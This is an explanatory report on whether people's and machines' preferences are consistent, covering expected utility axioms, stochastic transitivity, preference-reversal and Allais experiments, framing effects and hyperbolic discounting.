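# Are machines more consistent than people, and what makes an agent's preferences rational?

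## What does it mean for preferences and beliefs to be consistent?

In the study of choice, consistency means how well an agent's preferences, choices or beliefs fit together. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied it for about a century, mostly in people, who are often inconsistent. They put a higher price on one option but choose the other, or make plans and drop them when the day comes. A calculator is as accurate at the end of a long column of figures as at the start, so it seems natural to expect that a machine that makes choices will contradict itself less than a person does.

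The expectation now matters in practice, because language models already contribute to work such as credit-risk assessment and medical diagnosis (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*). A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and then gets further training to answer and act. The calculator is a poor guide to these models in one respect. Every sum has a right answer, and a device that always gives the right answer cannot contradict itself, but a choice between a job in Leeds and one in Bristol may have no right answer. If it has none, an observer can only check whether the choice fits with the agent's other choices, and "fits" can mean several different things.

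### Five kinds of consistency

A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Someone who believes that the chemist shuts at noon on Sundays, that today is Sunday, and that she can collect a prescription there at three today has inconsistent beliefs, whatever her preferences are. Probabilistic consistency is a similar requirement for degrees of belief. If someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 40%, either figure could be right, but not both, because they add up to 110%.

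Preferences can also clash. A preference is a comparative attitude in which the agent ranks one option above another or is indifferent between them. Suppose a guest prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Each preference makes sense on its own, but together they give her host no way to pick her a drink, since she prefers another drink to each of the three.

Preferences are also inconsistent if they violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking. A shopper violates it if she chooses a green coat over a grey one but names a higher price for the grey when asked what each is worth to her. Preferences can be inconsistent over time too. For example, someone decides on Sunday evening to go for a run before work on Monday, but at six on Monday morning she would rather sleep, though she has learned nothing relevant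 overnight.

Consistency is different from repeatability, which means giving the same answer each time the same question is asked. The comparison with the calculator relies on repeatability. A drinks machine that followed the guest's three preferences would always serve tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, so its choices would be repeatable but inconsistent. A person who chooses tea over coffee on most mornings is less repeatable than the machine but may still have a consistent ranking of drinks. The two properties are easy to confuse in language models. As Song and colleagues note, the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers are fixed for a given input, so a researcher can measure them again and get the same numbers. The model's answers to different questions may still be inconsistent with one another.

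### Four axioms and a theorem

The standard account of consistency among preferences comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set it out in the 1940s. It concerns choices between gambles whose probabilities the agent knows. Write A ≻ B if the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B if she is indifferent, and A ≽ B if one or the other holds. Write pA + (1 − p)C for a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The axioms are these:

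- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that B ~ pA + (1 − p)C. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third outcome into both sides, with the same probability, leaves the ranking as it was.

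All four are more demanding than they look. Completeness requires a person to have a view on every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda, which does not mean she finds the two equally bad. Some gaps in a person's preferences close once she learns or reflects more. Others could close in several ways, and some may never close because she has no common scale for what the options offer. Often she does not need a complete ranking. If she can choose among five objects and knows that she likes the first best, she can leave the other four unranked.

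Preferences can violate transitivity when the differences between options are too small to notice. The encyclopedia's example is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between them. Transitivity would then require her to be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but if she takes her coffee black, she prefers the first.

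Continuity requires an agent to accept some risk of a worse outcome in exchange for any improvement, provided the risk is small enough. A mother who would not accept any risk to her child's life, however tiny, in exchange for a better car violates it. Independence requires a traveller who prefers Rome to Lisbon to prefer "heads Rome, tails stay at home" to "heads Lisbon, tails stay at home", since tails leaves her at home either way.

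Completeness and transitivity alone let an observer assign a number to each option in a finite set, with higher numbers for better options. These numbers show only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 100, 2, 1. According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences also satisfy the other two axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome such that, for any two gambles L and M, L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. A gamble's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Conversely, any agent who ranks gambles by the expectation of such a function satisfies all four axioms. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

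The proof constructs the utility function. Suppose Rome is the traveller's best outcome, with utility 1, and staying at home is her worst, with utility 0. By continuity, there is some chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, that she finds exactly as good as Lisbon for certain. If that chance is 60%, the utility of Lisbon is 0.6. Now suppose she is offered an even chance of Rome or Lisbon. By independence, we can replace Lisbon with the 60% chance of Rome, which makes the whole gamble an 80% chance of Rome (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6). She must therefore prefer it to a 70% chance of Rome. Every gamble can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome against the worst, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

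The axioms don't require an agent to maximise money. Someone with $1,000 in savings can refuse to stake it on a 20% chance of $10,000 without breaking any axiom, even though the bet is worth $2,000 on average. Her refusal is consistent if each extra dollar adds less to her utility than the one before.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent calculates anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed utilities from preferences, so Rome has the higher utility because the traveller prefers it, not the other way round. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* points out that rational agents only act as if they maximise expected utility; they need not do so explicitly, or even have the concept. A machine might therefore satisfy the axioms without storing a utility function.

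The theorem also doesn't establish that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. It is a conditional, so a person who dislikes the conclusion can reject one of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the idea that expected utility describes all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Defenders of the axioms need a further argument, such as the money pump argument, which claims that a trader could offer an agent who violates the axioms a series of trades that she would accept one by one but that would leave her certain to be worse off.

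*Decision Theory* describes a subjective version of expected utility theory for cases where the agent isn't given the probabilities. In this version, the probabilities are her own degrees of belief about the state of the world. The expected utility of an act A is then the sum, over the possible states S, of P(S) × u(A(S)), where A(S) is what the act leads to in that state. An agent who fits this version must have consistent probabilities as well as consistent preferences.

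### When choices are noisy

Experimenters test consistency by observing choices, and choices vary. A person offered the same two snacks on Monday and Thursday may take a different one each time. Song and colleagues call transitivity an algebraic statement, which involves no random variables, so applying it to an agent whose choices fluctuate takes an extra step.

Treating every cycle in a person's choices as a sign of inconsistent preferences ignores random error. Suppose a person always ranks A above B above C, but picks the wrong option one time in five, independently for each pair. If she chooses once from each of the three pairs, the chance that her answers form a cycle is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 for one direction plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 for the other, or 16%. The test would therefore wrongly label her preferences inconsistent about one time in six.

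The usual remedy is a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value and random noise makes choices vary. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) writes this as U = λ + ε, where λ is the option's fixed value and ε is noise that averages zero. For each choice, the agent draws new noise for both options and picks the one with the higher U. In one common form, the logit model, the probability of choosing A over B is e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)), where u(A) and u(B) are the options' fixed values. If A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, the agent has a 73% chance of choosing A over B, 73% of choosing B over C, and 88% of choosing A over C. The last figure is the largest because A and C differ most in value.

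Preference needs a new definition in this setting. Block and Marschak, whose proposal *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choices, adopts, count an agent as weakly preferring A to B if she chooses A at least half the time. Write P(A, B) for the probability that she chooses A over B. Transitivity then comes in several strengths, of which two matter most:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, so is P(A, C).
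- Strong stochastic transitivity: if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

The weak form is ordinary transitivity applied to Block and Marschak's definition. The strong form adds a claim about noise. Si (2026) explains in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that the strong form follows from any random utility model that draws the noise for each option independently from the same distribution, because in such a model only the distance between the options' values determines how reliably the agent picks the better one.

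Suppose an agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. She passes the weak test, since 60% is more than half, but fails the strong test, which requires at least 90%. Si gives these figures as a case where A and C are hard to compare. Two laptops with different brands, operating systems and processors are hard to compare even if one is clearly the better buy, while two that differ only in colour are easy to compare. The agent's ranking is consistent, but she fails the strong test because it assumes that every comparison is equally easy. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found many violations of the strong form in experiments but little evidence against the weak one.

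A second way to allow for variation is to treat the ranking itself as random. In the mixture model, the agent draws a complete, transitive ranking at random for each choice, as if her mood determined it, and follows it without error. The model is testable. If 90% of the rankings put A over B and 90% put B over C, then at least 80% do both, and all of those put A over C. So a 60% share for A over C is impossible, and the agent in the last paragraph fails this test although she passes the weak one. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) applied both criteria to the participants in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a study by Kalenscher and colleagues. In their commentary on the study, they argued that its own index of intransitivity was not based on a quantitative model of choice.

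The mixture model applies equally to a crowd in which each person has a firm ranking, so pooled choices can fail a consistency test even when every person is consistent. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. Treated as one person's choices, these shares fail the strong test. But a population could produce exactly these shares without any noise if 58% rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 3% rank them KitKat, fruit, M&M's; 23% rank them fruit, KitKat, M&M's; and 16% rank them fruit, M&M's, KitKat.

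Pooling people's rankings can produce a cycle. If three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785.

| Source of the choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak test | Strong test | Mixture of orderly rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
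| Fixed values, equal noise | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | passes | passes | passes |
| One agent, A and C hard to compare | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | passes | fails | fails |
| Snack choices, many people pooled | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | passes | fails | passes |
| Three equal groups pooled | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | passes |

A single person can end up in the same cycle as the three groups, for example by comparing flats on rent, light and distance from work and choosing whichever flat wins on two of the three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining rankings on separate criteria like these meets four plausible conditions and also produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.

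To estimate a person's choice probabilities, an experimenter has to ask the same question many times, and the person may get bored or remember her last answer. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by using a language model whose internals are open and reading the probability of each answer directly from its output. They still have to decide which of the tests to apply, and the table shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

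### Choices, attitudes and what is worth wanting

So far this report has treated choices as evidence of preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice instead, with no reference to mental states. This definition is appealing for the study of machines because it applies to anything that selects among options, without requiring researchers to decide whether it has a mind. Economists have largely not followed him, however, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view of preference as a mental ordering now dominates in economics and psychology.

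There are good reasons to doubt Samuelson's definition of preference as choice. People have preferences even where they have no choice. Someone holding a lottery ticket would rather win than lose, but can't choose the result. People also choose by mistake. If a diner misreads the menu and orders tripe, the definition implies that he wanted tripe. This matters in value learning, where a machine infers what people want instead of being given a fixed goal. A machine built on Samuelson's definition would treat every mistaken choice as what the person wanted.

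Here "preference" means the attitude, which limits what experiments on language models can establish. Song and colleagues say explicitly that they measure the structure of a model's outputs and make no claim about an underlying cognitive process. If the outputs are inconsistent, no stable ranking is guiding them. A model with consistent outputs behaves as if it had preferences, but whether it has the attitude itself remains open.

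A consistent ranking need not be a ranking of good things, either. The word "utility" misleads here because it once meant pleasure or benefit, but in the modern theory it means a position in a ranking. *CurmElo* states that its use of the term does not imply that what people choose is good. The four axioms place no limit on what the outcomes are, so they can be satisfied by a person who cares only about strangers, a miser, or a machine that ranks outcomes only by how many parking fines it has issued.

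## How do people's choices contradict one another?

Experimenters have observed people violating most of the requirements in the previous section. One of the most studied violations is preference reversal, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected. This violates procedure invariance.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Consider two bets on a roulette wheel with 36 numbers. The safer bet wins $4 on 35 of the numbers and loses $1 on the last one. The long shot wins $16 on 11 of the numbers and loses $1.50 on the other 25. Their average payoffs are almost equal:

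- Safer bet: 35/36 × $4 − 1/36 × $1 = $3.86
- Long shot: 11/36 × $16 − 25/36 × $1.50 = $3.85

A person may prefer either bet, depending on how she feels about risk, but she should both choose the bet she prefers and put the higher price on it. Many people instead choose the safer bet but ask for more money to give up the long shot, say $5.50 compared with $4 for the safer bet.

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted this pattern before testing for it. They had already found that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they put on bets depended mostly on the amounts of money. They therefore paired bets with better odds against bets with bigger prizes. In three experiments, students first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced every bet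 separately.

| Experiment | Participants | Price requested | Stakes | Share of safer-bet choices with a higher price on the long shot | Share of long-shot choices with a higher price on the safer bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | to sell | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | to buy | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | to sell | real | 56% | 11% |

The reversals ran mostly in the predicted direction. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they chose the safer bet. Indifference doesn't explain this, because students who chose the safer bet rated their preference for it about as strong when they went on to reverse (an average of 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 4) as when they didn't (3.06).

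The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. Each student saw every pair three times, and before the last, binding choice the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers. The prices also had consequences, through what economists call the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. After a student named his selling price, a spin of the wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise he played it. He therefore had no reason to exaggerate, because asking more than the bet was worth to him could only make him miss a good offer.

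The economists Grether and Plott (1979) wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The effect threatened economic theory because on its face it suggested that people don't optimise anything, even in very simple choices. Grether and Plott listed every explanation they could think of that would leave the theory unharmed, including weak incentives, confusion about the task, and the possibility that subjects behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They then used the same kind of bets, including the pair above, and paid one group a flat fee while another group played for real money.

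Among subjects who chose the safer bet, the reversal rate was 56% with the flat fee and 70% with real stakes. This result doesn't support the idea that incentives would remove the problem. The increase doesn't prove that money makes people less consistent, however, since the percentage also depends on who chooses the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found the effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so it isn't confined to students. It occurred there even for bets that lose money on average.

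Experience in a market seems to reduce preference reversals more than money alone does. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) varied incentives, repetition and feedback in market and non-market settings. Collins and James (2015) credit Grether and Cox with making reversals less common.

Some people keep their answers even after someone explains the contradiction. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students in their third experiment and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed after a little persuasion, three changed only after the experimenter showed them how their answers exposed them to a money pump, and two refused.

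Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript of the interview with one of those two. He had chosen the safer bet over the long shot all three times, but priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein talked him through buying the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safer bet, and selling that back for 401, which would leave him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He saw the problem immediately, but still said he would be happier playing the safer bet. He also thought it would be wrong to price the long shot below 400, because it was worth more to him than that.

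### Why prices and choices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. They start from the prize because it is in dollars, like the price, while a probability is hard to convert into dollars. The long shot's $16 prize needs a large adjustment, while the safer bet's $4 prize needs almost none. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

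Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets that varied in both gains and losses, supports this account because prices responded to the gains and choices to the losses. More students priced the long shot above the safer bet when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had no relation to how many chose it (−0.03). Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller loss, but the difference in losses had no effect on prices.

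In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman developed the idea into a general principle they called scale compatibility: people give more weight to payoffs when they state a price than when they choose, because prices and payoffs are in the same unit. They concluded that overpricing of long shots was the main cause of reversals, and used the same principle to explain reversed preferences between payments at different dates.

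A rival explanation is that people price the bets accurately but have intransitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers the long shot to $4.50, $4.50 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. She will truthfully price the long shot above $4.50 and the safer bet below it, and still choose the safer bet. Regret theory, in which the value of an option depends on what the agent would have got from the alternative, allows such cycles. But if intransitivity is the right explanation, the cycle should also appear when people only choose and never state a price.

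Such cycles do appear, and more often in the direction that would explain reversals. However, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, show that noise can produce this imbalance too. For example, a group of people might all be indifferent between the two bets and value each bet at slightly less than some sum of cash. Their choices vary more for the long shot, so they take it over the cash 27% of the time, but take the safer bet over the cash only 7% of the time. The chance of the cycle "long shot over cash, cash over safer bet, safer bet over long shot" is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%. An experimenter who saw this imbalance would probably conclude that these people had intransitive preferences, although each of them has a consistent underlying ranking.

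Loomes and Pogrebna avoided the problem by repeating the choices. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between a 30% chance of £40 and each of nine sums of cash from £4 to £12, four times per sum. They did the same for a safer bet, a 70% chance of £15. A person's value for a bet was inferred as the sum at which she chose the bet half the time, so she never had to name a price. The median value was a little over £9 for the safer bet and £7 for the riskier one, and people chose the safer bet in 83% of direct choices between the two, so the values and the choices agreed. Across the two experiments, inferring values this way left few reversals, and those were small. When the same people were asked for prices with a standard incentive procedure, the usual strong pattern of reversals returned.

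This is good evidence that intransitivity is not the main cause. Tversky and colleagues, using a different method, had already attributed only about 5% to 10% of the effect to intransitive preferences.

Another possible cause is the method of eliciting prices. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, someone who names a price is accepting a compound gamble, with some chance of selling at each of various offers and some chance of playing the bet. Naming what the bet is worth to her is her best answer if her preferences satisfy independence, but otherwise it may not be. A person with stable preferences could therefore appear to reverse them.

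Tversky and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by using only the order of the prices. Their participants played either the bet they had chosen or the one they had priced higher, each with a 50% chance. Reversals persisted, and they concluded that violations of independence can't adequately explain them. Loomes and Pogrebna object that this scheme gave participants no reason to state exact prices, so the results are weak evidence that people price long shots too high. In Loomes and Pogrebna's own data, people overpriced all the bets.

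### How much of the gap could be random error?

Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether simple mistakes could explain their results. In their model, a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet, and everyone reports the wrong preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the first experiment, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295. They rejected the model because this product can never exceed 0.25.

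But real errors are rarely so uniform. People make more of them when two options are close in value, and some people make more than others. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines what choices and prices would look like if each person had one stable value for a bet, y, and made errors of this more realistic kind. A person choosing between options acts as if the bet were worth y + ε₁, and a person pricing the bet reports y + ε₂. Both errors average zero, but one may typically be larger than the other.

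Suppose a bet is worth $10 to someone and the alternative is $8 in cash. If her errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $4 when she chooses and $2 when she states a price, she will take the cash 31% of the time but price the bet below $8 only 16% of the time. She looks more cautious when she chooses than when she prices, even though the bet is worth the same to her in both cases. The usual test of stable preferences checks whether the two percentages are equal, but this would be valid only if the two kinds of error had the same distribution.

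The gap that noise can produce between people's choices and their prices depends on what one assumes about the noise. If each person's errors are symmetric around zero and people can differ in any way, the gap in a group can reach 50 percentage points. In the first experiment Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, participants chose the safer bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time, a gap of 39 points. The strictest general assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues tested add that people's values are also spread symmetrically and are unrelated to their errors. Under these assumptions, both percentages must fall on the same side of 50%. The 1971 result misses this by one point, which sampling error could easily explain.

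O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments. In 72% of them, people were more likely to choose the safer option than to price it higher, as the traditional view predicts. But even under the strict assumptions, only 20% of the experiments departed from stable preferences by more than sampling error could explain.

This evidence for stable preferences is weaker than it sounds, because the tests are lenient. Even the strict test accepts half of all possible pairs of percentages. A more demanding test requires matching each person's choices with her own prices. O'Donoghue and colleagues had this data for another 424 experiments, which they sorted into 84 groups. Assuming that both values and errors were normally distributed, they rejected stable average preferences in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method.

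The direction of these failures doesn't fit the traditional account. People were more cautious when choosing than when pricing in about half of the groups, and less cautious in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared cash with a two-outcome bet, and prices when the bet had three outcomes. O'Donoghue and colleagues leave this pattern for future work. They also warn that a rejection may mean their assumptions about noise are wrong, and the prices in their data were in fact not symmetric.

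Noise can therefore explain much more of the classic evidence than Lichtenstein and Slovic's model implied, but probably not all of it. Errors that average zero can't raise people's prices on average, but Loomes and Pogrebna found that the same people valued bets more highly when they stated prices than when they made repeated choices.

### Do people have cyclical preferences?

Even if intransitivity contributes little to preference reversal, it might appear elsewhere. The best-known attempt to produce it is an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five bets whose chances of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 while their prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring bets looked almost equally likely to win.

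Tversky expected people comparing neighbouring bets to ignore the small difference in probability and choose the larger prize. When they compared the first bet with the fifth, he expected the difference in probability to be obvious and people to choose the better odds. Someone who follows this rule prefers the first bet to the second, the second to the third, and so on down to the fifth, but prefers the fifth to the first. Several of his participants chose in roughly this way.

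Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to show the pattern, so he showed that some people can be intransitive, not that most are. His participants also made each choice 20 times and their answers varied, which raises the statistical problem from the previous section. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985, they found that only one of the eight clearly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

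In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that many reports of intransitivity had pooled the choices of different people or had made too little allowance for chance. They ran a new version of Tversky's experiment with 18 participants, and nearly all of the participants' choices were compatible with the mixture model. On this evidence, most people don't have cyclical preferences. However, the model lets a person's ranking change from one question to the next, so someone whose choices fit it may still contradict her earlier choices.

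### The Allais choices

Violations of independence are easier to find. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented an audience of economists in Paris with choices like these:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

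Most people choose A the first time and B the second. Both choices seem sensible. A guaranteed million is hard to give up for a gamble that might pay nothing. In the second choice, both options will probably pay nothing, so it seems worth giving up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as large.

But no one who maximises expected utility can make both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A in the first choice means that

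u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring B in the second choice means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

So 0.11u(1) would have to be both greater and less than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). This is impossible whatever the utilities are, so dislike of risk, in the sense of valuing each extra dollar less than the one before, doesn't remove the contradiction. The choices contradict each other because they violate independence. In each row, A and B share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first row and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part shouldn't affect the preference. Allais thought that both choices were reasonable and the axiom was wrong, a defence discussed in a later section.

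In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Tversky reported a version with smaller, hypothetical sums. Of 72 people, 82% chose a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another choice, 83% took a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. At least three fifths of the people made both choices, a combination that expected utility theory rules out. List and Haigh found in 2005 that professional traders showed the effect less often than students, so training or experience may reduce it.

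Ordinary noise is a poor explanation here. For someone who maximises expected utility, the difference in utility between A and B is the same in both rows. In the logit model from the previous section, the chance of choosing an option depends only on this difference, so she would choose A equally often in both. Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose the option corresponding to A 82% of the time in one case and 17% in the other. To explain this gap by noise, a defender of expected utility would have to say that the noise differs greatly between the two rows.

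### One outcome, two descriptions

People's preferences can also change when only the wording does. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first programme, although saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

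Because each student saw only one version, the experiment didn't show that any individual student's choices were contradictory. But if the groups were alike, at least half the students would have changed their answer with the wording.

In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants across 36 samples and found an effect in the same direction, about half the original size.

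Its interpretation is less secure. The psychologist David Mandel argued in the same year that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the two descriptions are not equivalent, and it is reasonable to like the first programme better when it is described in terms of lives saved. In Mandel's experiments, the effect vanished when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact. If he is right, part of the apparent inconsistency in this experiment arises because participants answered a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask.

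## Why do people's preferences change as a reward draws near?

The contradictions in the last section arise between choices made at about the same time. The runner from the first section, by contrast, turned against her Sunday plan on Monday morning without having learned anything new. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. The usual explanation is discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Whether discounting makes someone's preferences inconsistent depends on how the discount changes with the delay.

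### Discounting at a constant rate

Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each extra day of delay. A reward of A dollars due in D days has a present value of A × d^D, where d is a number below 1, such as 0.98 for a loss of 2% a day.

Suppose someone can have $50 on one date or $100 thirty days later. If each day of delay reduces a reward's value to her by 2%, the $100 is worth about $55 on the earlier date, so she prefers to wait. She has the same preference two months ahead and on the day itself, because each day that passes raises both values by the same proportion. If she were less patient and the reduction were 3% a day, the $100 would be worth only about $40 on the earlier date, and she would prefer the $50 no matter how far away the two dates were.

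Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the discount depends only on the delay, only exponential discounting keeps a person's preferences consistent over time. He considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and keeps revising her plan, but a simpler version of the argument uses two dated rewards. She gives a reward D days away the weight w(D), with w(0) = 1. For her preference between rewards g days apart never to flip, whatever the amounts, the ratio w(D + g) / w(D) must be the same at every D. At D = 0 this ratio is w(g), so w(D + g) = w(D) × w(g) for all delays. The only smooth functions that satisfy this equation have the form w(D) = d^D.

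The condition about delay matters because people also care about particular dates. Strotz's example is champagne on his birthday, 26 September. If he values champagne more on that day than on others, the extra value depends on the date and stays the same as September approaches, so it gives him no reason to change his plans.

### Discounting that slows with delay

Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate falls as the delay grows. The standard formula is V = A / (1 + kD), where V is the present value and k sets how steeply the person discounts. If k is 0.1 per day, a reward loses 9% of its value over the first day of delay but only 1.4% between the 60th day and the 61st. The same choice between $50 and $100 thirty days later now looks like this:

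| Days until the $50 | Value of the $50 | Value of the $100 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.1 | 10.0 | $100 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 12.5 | $100 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 16.7 | neither |
| 10 | 25.0 | 20.0 | $50 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | $50 |

Sixty days ahead, she plans to wait for the $100. Twenty days before the $50 is due, she is indifferent, and after that she prefers the $50. Both rewards gain value for her as their dates approach, but the nearer one gains faster. The extra thirty days add little to a long wait, but they are the whole wait for the $100 once the $50 is due.

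Economists often use a simpler model, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson took up in 1997. In this beta-delta model, the value of a stream of utilities u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + ...).

The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting, and β, if below 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. This extra preference for the present is called present bias. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) illustrates it with a healthy option that yields 25 units of utility immediately and 200 in the next period, and an unhealthy option that yields 100 in each. If β = 0.5 and δ = 1, someone choosing now prefers the unhealthy option (100 + 50 = 150, against 25 + 100 = 125). Someone choosing one period in advance prefers the healthy one, because β then halves every amount (225 / 2 = 112.5, against 200 / 2 = 100).

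In the beta-delta model a person changes her mind only when something becomes immediate, while the hyperbolic discounter in the table changes hers twenty days earlier. Some evidence favours the hyperbola. George Ainslie and a colleague reported in 1983 that people who preferred $50 in three months to $100 in nine months did not prefer $50 in twelve months to $100 in eighteen. Neither reward was immediate in either choice, so β can't explain the difference.

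### Do people switch?

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler reported answers that suggest people's discount rates fall as rewards get further away. People said that $15 at once was worth the same as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. These answers correspond to annual discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%. But the three-month rate might be higher because the period is short, not because it is near. Daniel Read later found that people discount more over a period when it is divided into shorter intervals. This could produce Thaler's pattern even if nobody's preferences change as a date approaches.

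A better test keeps the time between the two rewards fixed and varies how far away both are. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995) ran this test in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, and 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays shrank. This is strong evidence against a constant discount rate. It isn't quite evidence that people abandon their plans, because the experimenters changed the delays on offer instead of following one pair of dates as they approached.

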